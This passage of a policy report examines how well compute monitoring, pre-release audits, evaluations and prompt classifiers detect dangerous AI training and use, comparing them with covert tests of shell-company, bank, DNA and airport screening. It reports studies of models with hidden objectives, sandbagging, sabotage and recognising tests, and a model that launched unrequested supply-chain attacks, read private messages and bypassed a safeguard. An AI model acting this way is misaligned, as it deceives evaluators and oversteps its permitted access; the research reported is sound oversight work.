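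The example simplifies by applying the rates to whole jobs. A job that lasts a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and if 3.06 per cent of them were wrongly flagged, a harmless job would trigger about 88 flags. Flagging only jobs in which most windows look like training would solve this if errors were spread randomly across windows, but they probably cluster in particular programs, as they did in Kimpson's test of prompt reading. A harmless program that resembles training will do so all day, so averaging over its windows will not clear it.

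A second check can help, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table continues the example, with the same rates for both checks.

| Rule for flagging a job | Undeclared runs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Both checks must agree, with independent errors | 9.8 | 9 | 51% |
| Both checks must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 153 | 6% |
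| Either check is enough, with independent errors | 10.0 | 602 | 2% |
| One check, on the 100 largest jobs only | 9.9 | 3 | 78% |

Requiring two checks to agree works well against careless developers but makes it easier for developers to hide training deliberately. If each check catches 43 per cent of disguised training and their errors are independent, requiring a flag from both catches only 18 per cent. Accepting a flag from either would catch 68 per cent but produce about 600 false alarms.

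The last row assumes that all 10 undeclared runs are among the 100 largest jobs. In that case, sorting by size helps more than a second classifier and costs a provider almost nothing. This is another argument for using a compute threshold as a first filter.

Kimpson's own method could serve as a second check with different weaknesses. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, the inspector records the chip's current while it does that work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from the recordings. The method needs no examples of training. On one H200 running a small language model, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.

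The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. No alarm occurred in that half-hour, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour in normal use. The monitor also depends heavily on its recordings. With one faulty set, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought all was well. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to test the monitor.

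### Runs split across several providers

A developer may divide a training run among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. If a run of 10^25 FLOP is split evenly among five providers, each records only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so none of them lists the run as a large job. Someone with all five sets of records would have the information needed to find it.

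Seferis and Fist (2025), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, examined whether compute structuring, their term for splitting or altering jobs to avoid regulation, can be detected. They based a detection method on what cloud providers can realistically observe, assessed it against a range of possible evaders, and concluded that detection is probably feasible. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this conclusion relies on each provider being able to classify the jobs on its own chips.

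Classification errors matter more if the authorities need to measure a split training run than if they only need to detect it. If each of the five providers recognises its part with a probability of 98.9 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is about 95 per cent. If a disguise lowers each provider's probability to 43 per cent, that chance falls to 1.5 per cent, and the authorities would almost certainly underestimate the size of the run. At least one provider would still recognise its part in 94 per cent of cases, but this is useful only if that provider's suspicion prompts the others to look.

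Someone has to collect the providers' records and recognise that five customer accounts belong to one developer. Providers compete and won't readily share customer lists, and they can't match accounts held under different company names unless they have established who is behind each. They would also have to report jobs well below the legal threshold. A reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would catch each fifth of the run in the example, but it would also flag many more harmless jobs, so a smaller share of flags would be correct.

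Shavit faced the same difficulty with owners who pool their chips, and he addressed it by treating all owners as one. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 of these, the scheme would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. It would also require access to chips in every country, which no government has agreed to.

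A training run split across data centres isn't suspicious in itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power needed for the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts and projects that it will reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few single sites can supply. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, companies already spread training over several data centres for this reason. Authorities looking for illicit split runs would therefore also find many lawful ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that developers might arrange their own hardware in groups that avoid registration. In that case, no provider would have records to share.

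### What a positive result leaves open

A flag from any of these classifiers means that some chips are probably training something. A provider can look up the job's size, but an inspector with only a power meter can't. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy A100 chips use per arithmetic operation and found that it varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. The same energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

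They expressed the hidden work that a meter can't exclude as a share of what the machine could do at full capacity on the declared kind of computation. In the worst case the share was 116 per cent, so the meter set no useful limit. It fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspector could re-run the declared work and had several further safeguards. If that figure carried over to a data centre of 50,000 chips, it would leave room for about 3,000 chips' worth of hidden work.

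An inspector can't tell from a power reading whether a run was declared without a list of declarations to compare it with. Even then, an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI work that the operator had forgotten to declare kept the monitor in alarm almost constantly, and so did a training run that discarded all its results and produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. Whether an undeclared run is unlawful depends on the duties a country places on developers and providers.

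The physical signal is least useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because training a harmful model can look exactly like training a harmless one. Shavit's scheme would reveal more than a power meter, since inspectors could use the developer's records to check what kind of data went into a run or how the model scored on agreed tests. But the scheme requires features that many chips already sold don't have, and it requires the developer to hand over genuine records.

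## Experiments on checking models during training, at release and in use

A power meter can show that chips are training a model, but finding out whether the model is dangerous requires examining its training data, the model itself or how people use it. Researchers have tested all three kinds of check since 2025. In many of the experiments, one group plants a fault in a model and another group, or software, tries to find it. Because the experimenters know which models have the fault, they can count misses and false alarms, which they couldn't do for a commercial model whose faults are unknown.

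### Removing dangerous text before training

A developer can limit what a model knows by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. A less strict version used a small language model to re-examine some of the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

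On one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models further on the missing subject. The gap lasted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best methods for suppressing knowledge a model has already learned can withstand. Those methods tend to leave the knowledge in the model and block access to it, so a little more training can restore access, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

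Filtering has to come early. *DETER* (2026), a paper on a related technique, cites findings that safeguards generally hold up better against later training when developers introduce them earlier in pre-training. A regulator who first sees a model at release is too late to ask for filtering, unless the developer restarts training.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, and a model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself. They add that a person could find it with the same search engine, so the model may contribute little. Filtering also seems to do little to reduce tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests, perhaps because these don't depend on precise facts from a small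 number of documents. It therefore protects against dangerous capabilities much more than against a model that acts outside its instructions.

The filter's durability looks less impressive when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if a suitable dataset is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and say the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

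Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Encouragingly, both the effect and the cost of reversing it grew with model size. But even their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained the lost performance after further training on the missing data, which cost between $47 and $79. This training used at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so an authority that watches for large training runs would not notice it.

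Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper also warns that dropping whole documents can remove too much good text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Outsiders can't judge how well developers remove unwanted text without losing good text. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering publicly by August 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

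### Searching a trained model for a hidden objective

A model can also pick up an unwanted objective from training data that looks harmless. To test whether auditors could detect one, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to separate the value of access to weights or training data from the teams' skill, but later experiments have varied the access directly.

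An automated auditor was less successful with the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its auditor found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained every model against confessing. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

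With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts and needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool added more than about two points.

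Access to internals helped in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the auditor found in only one of 16 runs by chatting with it. A tool that translates internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to eight, although two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often neglected a useful tool or followed false leads from a noisy one. Their auditor ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might get more out of the same access.

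Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher who normally helps run the company's pre-release audits then had two hours to tell them apart using about 2,100 test transcripts from an automated auditor, and he classified all five correctly.

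The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were hard to spot in a summary covering thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An outside assessor who received only the summary would probably have missed two of the saboteurs, which is a good reason to ask for the transcripts. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, so the researcher achieved a perfect score on an easy version of the task.

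### What a test before release measures

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some pre-release evaluations measure what a model can do, others test for problematic behaviour, and others assess the company's safety procedures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a capability test. The security firm gave OpenAI's newest model real software and hardware to attack, with no planted weakness, and recorded whether it reached a goal that the testers could verify. The model did substantially better than its predecessor at three levels of difficulty but solved nothing at the highest level.

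A capability score can be too high or too low. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a four-choice biology test, where random guessing would score 25. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A score may be too low because the model refuses, lacks a tool that a customer would later give it, or performs below its ability.

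Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with other researchers on a blind trial of whether testers can detect it. One team trained two of five models to underperform, as described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and measuring their internal activity. They identified only one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

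In a second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing. Training was much better at bringing out a model's full ability than at proving that the model had been hiding it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

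That may be enough for a release decision, since a regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it first scored low. It is also a reason to let evaluators train a model as well as question it. Taylor and colleagues caution that planted underperformance may be easier to remove than the kind that might arise by itself. They also couldn't estimate a reliable detection rate, because the exercise had only ten models and one team of testers.

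### When a model recognises the test

A behaviour test can mislead if the model recognises the test and acts differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

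These figures depend on how the researchers ask. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08. The researchers also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would mention it unprompted or behave differently.

Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows the model's rate of saying that it recognised a test rising from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which reinforcement learning aimed only at capability led the model to reason about how to satisfy the graders. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of recognition in models that had only been pre-trained, and later fine-tuning on examples made those signs stronger. Developers therefore probably can't avoid the problem by dropping one late stage of training.

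Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in 0.8 per cent of tests. If they ran 100 tests, they would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing none, compared with less than 2 per cent if the model couldn't recognise tests.

More realistic tests are an obvious remedy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a deployed model would work with. The score for how well the audits passed as real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The audited models' rate of cheating on coding tasks didn't change significantly, so the less realistic audits had probably not understated it by much.

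Researchers disagree about how much models' ability to recognise tests already undermines evaluations. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field is losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching, according to an open statement quoted by NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond their task. Both could be right, because test results can still provide some evidence when models recognise tests, though it is weaker.

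### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the cyber capability level that its rules call Critical. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release.

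AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and found a problem with its behaviour as well as its capabilities. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The targets were outside the permitted scope, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* identifies them as simulated maintainers of open-source software.

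A much larger simulation by OpenAI produced the opposite ranking. Socket reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. Astra's cases included using a service credential to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard on a live system. Astra was therefore flagged less than half as often as Sol, whereas in AISI's scenario it misbehaved more than four times as often. Both results can be right because the tasks were different, but relying on only one of them for a release decision would have been misleading.

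AISI tested the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block harmful requests and answers. In its account of another AISI test, OpenAI explains that testing this way measures the model's underlying capability. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to someone who steals the parameters, or to staff who use the model internally without those classifiers. It does not predict what customers will see.

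Rare misbehaviour also takes many runs to find. The 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks, so a test of 100 such tasks would have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding any. Outside evaluators rarely have time to run thousands. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. Embedded assessments could give outsiders longer access. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

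### Screening prompts and answers

Once a model is in use, the developer can screen customers' questions and the model's answers with a classifier, which can block a harmful exchange before the answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

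A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a two-stage version that used 3.5 per cent as much computing as the researchers' version of the previous system. The first stage, which uses very little computing, checks the model's internal activity as it writes and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial alongside real traffic, the first stage sent on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

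The two stages also catch different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared the stages' scores on attempts to get around the safeguards and found that they overlapped less than the scores of two classifiers of the same kind. Combining the stages let fewer harmful exchanges through than using either alone, as the theory of paired checks predicts.

Anthropic tested the system by offering rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, meaning an approach that worked on more than five of the questions. No approach worked on all eight. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts.

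That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, down from 0.019, but one discovery is too few for a firm comparison. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. No safeguard of this kind is complete, and experts outside the reward programme got past an intermediate version with substantial effort.

At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a service with ten million daily requests would refuse 5,000 of them a day. If ten of the ten million were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, only 0.2 per cent of its flags would be correct. A share that low would be useless to a compute provider deciding whether to stop a customer's training run. It is more tolerable here because refusals are automatic and a harmless user usually loses only one answer.

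These figures don't measure how much real misuse the system detects, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests get through unnoticed. Paid testers may also try harder than criminals do, or use different methods. The system was built to detect content about a few kinds of weapon, and it would have much more trouble with fraud, where the text alone rarely reveals the intent.

### Why open-weight models escape these safeguards

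A classifier protects a hosted model because the developer runs both on its own computers, which every request has to pass through. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on a machine they choose and can leave the classifier out. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but Maiwald and colleagues note that further training can often undo them cheaply.

The screening figures therefore apply only to attempts on hosted models. Suppose a classifier stops 99 per cent of attempted misuse on those models, but 30 per cent of all attempts use open-weight models, which it does not screen. It then stops about 69 per cent of all attempts. If the open-weight share grows to half, the same classifier stops just under 50 per cent.

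Such a shift is plausible because O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. An ability that a company guards with a classifier this year may be available without one next year. Filtering training data can still help when a model's parameters will be public, and a capability test can help if it leads the developer to withhold them.

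| Stage | What the check sees | Best measured result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The text a model will learn from | The gap in knowledge withstood about 300 million tokens of later training (O'Brien and colleagues) | People can supply the missing information later |
| After training, inside the developer | The model's behaviour and internal activity | A researcher with an automated auditor classified five models out of five correctly (Treutlein and colleagues) | The planted saboteurs didn't hide, and real ones might |
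| At release | Answers and actions in chosen scenarios | AISI found unrequested attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs (The Next Web) | Results depend on the scenario, and models may recognise tests |
| Use of a hosted model | Every prompt and answer | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, with 0.05% of real traffic flagged (Cunningham and colleagues) | Undetected misuse is uncounted, and text may not reveal intent |
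| Use of an open-weight model | Only what the user chooses to share | No comparable measurement | The user can leave the check out |

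## Test purchases and covert tests of screening in other fields

Planting known faults, as in the auditing experiments, also works on screening systems already in use. Without warning the system's operators, a tester sends in a customer, an order or an object that the system should stop, and records whether it does. The share stopped is a direct estimate of the detection rate. If the tester also sends harmless cases, the share of those stopped estimates the false-alarm rate.

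Compliance statistics can't supply either number. Counts of seizures, prosecutions and suspicious-activity reports include only what somebody noticed, so a rise could mean better detection or more crime. A survey of laws shows what firms are required to do, but their actual practice may differ greatly. Covert tests also have a weakness, because they measure how well a system detects the tester's disguise, and a real offender's disguise may be better or worse.

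### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody can trace it to its owner, it is very useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make owners traceable. In practice, traceability depends on the firms that set up companies. These firms are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense and are supposed to ask customers for proof of identity.

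Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents the firm would need. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identification at all.

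Those percentages count refusals as replies. A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), separates refusals from other replies for 7,146 of the approaches. About 2,000 replies came from firms willing to do business. In roughly a third of these, the firm asked for certified identification, in another third it accepted a weaker form, and in 30 per cent it asked for none.

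The emails also differed in how suspicious the customer looked. The researchers assigned them to firms at random, so that any difference in the replies came from the email. The harmless version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption version came from a government procurement consultant in a country with a reputation for corruption. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In another version, the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table excludes a separate American sample and gives results as shares of all emails sent.

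| Customer | No reply | Refused | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| Offer to pay extra | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

The corruption signals did not change a customer's chance of getting an anonymous company. The terrorism signals reduced it from 9 to 5 per cent, but firms refused these customers no more often than harmless ones, so a refusal gave almost no indication of which kind of customer had asked.

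In the study by Findley and colleagues, firms that replied seem to have applied the same routine to every customer. Of these firms, 34 per cent asked the harmless customer for certified documents, compared with 33 per cent for the corruption profile and 37 per cent for the terrorism profile. Findley and colleagues also report that risky customers faced fewer demands for certified identification overall, but most of that drop comes from firms that didn't reply.

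Firms could have been screening out risky customers by not replying. To check, the researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that message too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Risk probably explains some of it, since the share of unanswered emails was 13 percentage points higher for the terrorism profile than for the harmless one.

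Reminding firms of the international rule or mentioning international penalties had no clear effect on how many waived identification. But in the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority, cut the share that required no identification from 11 to 8 per cent. That fits the deterrence condition, since an American firm has more reason to expect a visit from the tax authority than from an international body in Paris.

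### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without requiring identification. The figure was 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich countries. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. Several places that license and inspect these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them.

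A jurisdiction's written laws were a poor guide to how its firms behaved. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with a score for each jurisdiction's financial rules in 2010 and found that the score accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation. They call this relationship relatively strong, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The United States performed far worse than its laws would suggest.

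They also repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules, with just over 5,400 approaches. The share of emails that led to an offer with no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share that led to a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because the second list of firms was longer and different, but the results make a large improvement unlikely.

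Reforms in those years included public registers of company owners, which several governments introduced without checking the entries. Britain's register, for example, listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

### Banks and their checklists

Banks are larger than company-formation firms and face much heavier fines, so they might be expected to screen more carefully. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this with real companies they had set up in countries with different reputations. According to the abstract of their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, a dozen companies sent more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 internationally connected banks for an account.

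Under international rules, banks should apply more scrutiny to riskier customers, but the banks tested hardly did so. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a 2021 draft of the study by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that 22.7 per cent of the emails received a reply. Banks refused more often when an email openly demanded secrecy or mentioned a link to Pakistan, which the researchers used to signal a risk of terrorist financing. But banks willing to do business did not ask riskier customers for more proof. The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, while the later abstract calls them moderately responsive, with small effects. The effects were much smaller than 116 political economists had predicted in the researchers' survey.

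Findley and colleagues suggest that this happens because large organisations handle applications by a fixed script, which leaves junior staff little room to judge an individual case. Greed doesn't explain it well, because the companies stated a turnover of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and the amount made no significant difference to how banks responded.

The draft also found that in about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank would have accepted a representative's documents instead of those of the company's real owner. Such a bank could complete its check without knowing whose money it held.

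The researchers in both experiments recorded firms' offers and stated requirements. The company-formation study stopped before any purchase, so some firms might have asked for more documents later. These results are best read as estimates of how firms screen at first contact.

### How much criminal money is stopped

Estimates of how much criminal money the authorities intercept are even more discouraging, at about 1 per cent or less. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the researcher Ronald Pol, who put the amount intercepted at about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1 per cent, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion. An article on interest.co.nz cites a United Nations estimate of 0.2 per cent from 2011 and a European one of 1.1 per cent from 2016. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Economic and Financial Crime* puts the share confiscated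 worldwide at less than 1 per cent.

The highest of these figures is eleven times the lowest, partly because they cover different regions and years. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much illicit money there is in total. F&D Magazine's *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026) gives the long-standing estimate of 2 to 5 per cent of the world economy, so any interception rate could differ by a factor of two and a half depending on which end of the range is used. UNODC's *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking* acknowledges that national data remain limited, and the abstract of Pol's own paper, reposted in climateerinvest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), calls the data "poorly validated".

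Interception also differs from detection, since a bank may report a suspicious payment that the police never pursue. No statistic counts the money that the controls deter criminals from trying to bank. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence for such deterrence and found no sign of it, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Their finding doesn't show that there is none. Judge and Kashyap (2024) also think the system is far from effective, but they accept in *Anti-Money Laundering* that its effects are hard to measure. The interception figures support the claim that most criminal money gets through, but they can't show where the controls fail, which the covert tests can do for at least one step.

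### Ordering DNA from 38 companies

Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request, to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening in 2024 by placing disguised orders that should have prompted a closer look. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 filled the order.

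Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software could not reliably flag proteins of concern that they had redesigned with AI tools. They then worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the software flagged an average of about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function. That figure excludes designs that were less likely to work. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers and did not order or make any DNA.

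The two results measure different things. A company that doesn't use the software gains nothing from the fix, and one that uses it may still ship a dangerous order after a careless review. So raising the software's detection rate to 97 per cent doesn't mean that companies would stop 97 per cent of dangerous orders, particularly if buyers can choose their supplier.

When the *Science* paper appeared, no federal law required every American supplier to screen, and British government guidance from 2024 was voluntary. In 2024 the American government had told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but this policy did not bind the companies. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it.

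### Airport checkpoints

The US Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the inspector general, sends undercover staff through airport checkpoints with banned items. In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got mock weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4 per cent. If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 1 and 12 per cent. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that equipment, procedures and human error had all contributed to the failures.

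A 2017 round again found weaknesses in all three. ABC News put the failure rate at around 80 per cent, which would mean detection had risen to about 20 per cent. But the inspector general classified the official rates, the number of tests and the methods, so nobody outside the government can tell whether screeners had improved or the tests had become easier.

Without covert tests, the agency that runs the checkpoints would know very little about its detection rate. Screeners often find forgotten pocket knives but almost never encounter a real bomb, so a checkpoint could be unable to detect bombs for years without anyone noticing. Regulators would have the same difficulty measuring how well they detect secret training runs if such runs are as rare as most people hope.

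### Uneven suppliers and persistent customers

A customer whom one supplier turns away can try others, so improving the average supplier's screening does little to stop someone who can look for the worst one. In the shell-company experiment, a harmless-looking customer had about a 9 per cent chance per email of an offer that required no identification. If replies are independent, the chance of at least one such offer after 20 emails is about 84 per cent for that customer and about 67 per cent for the terrorism profile.

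These results are only partly discouraging for oversight of computing power, because thousands of firms sell shell companies while a few providers dominate the rental of AI chips. A buyer who could approach only five suppliers, each with the same 9 per cent chance of making an offer, would get at least one offer about 36 per cent of the time. A provider is also likely to meet a customer who wants thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a shell company can be sold after one email. The shell-company results are a better guide to small orders, including those that split a training run among several accounts.

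The tax havens' good record suggests that licensing and regular inspection can raise standards, even in places with a reputation for secrecy. It also suggests that a government should test its own compute providers before imposing customer checks on foreign ones.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Findley and colleagues needed no permission from the firms they tested and could run much the same experiment again ten years later. The airport tests depended on an official body with special powers, and the public has had to rely on leaks for the results. A regulator for AI could publish detection rates but keep the disguises secret, so that outsiders could follow progress without violators learning how to evade screening.

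A covert test of a compute provider could copy the bank experiment and stop once the provider had made an offer. This would be cheap but would test only the checks on new customers. Testing whether the provider notices an undeclared training run means paying for one. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 5,300 A100 chips for ten weeks would cost about $18 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Testers would have to use much smaller runs, which a provider might reasonably ignore. They would also need legal authority, since giving a company false information to obtain a service can be fraud. The bank researchers avoided that risk by using real companies and telling the truth about them.

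At a release gate, the equivalent of a mock bomb is a model with a planted fault, submitted to evaluators who don't know about the fault. Treutlein and colleagues' test with three saboteurs came close to this, although their auditor knew he was looking for saboteurs. A routine test would hide the faulty model among ordinary submissions. Unlike a mock bomb, though, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

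Classifiers that screen requests to hosted models are a closer counterpart to the DNA software fix, because in both cases outsiders can find a weakness, report it privately and measure detection again after the repair. But users of an open-weight model can remove the classifier, whereas DNA has to be manufactured, usually by a supplier who sees the order.

### Who the customer is and what the customer wants

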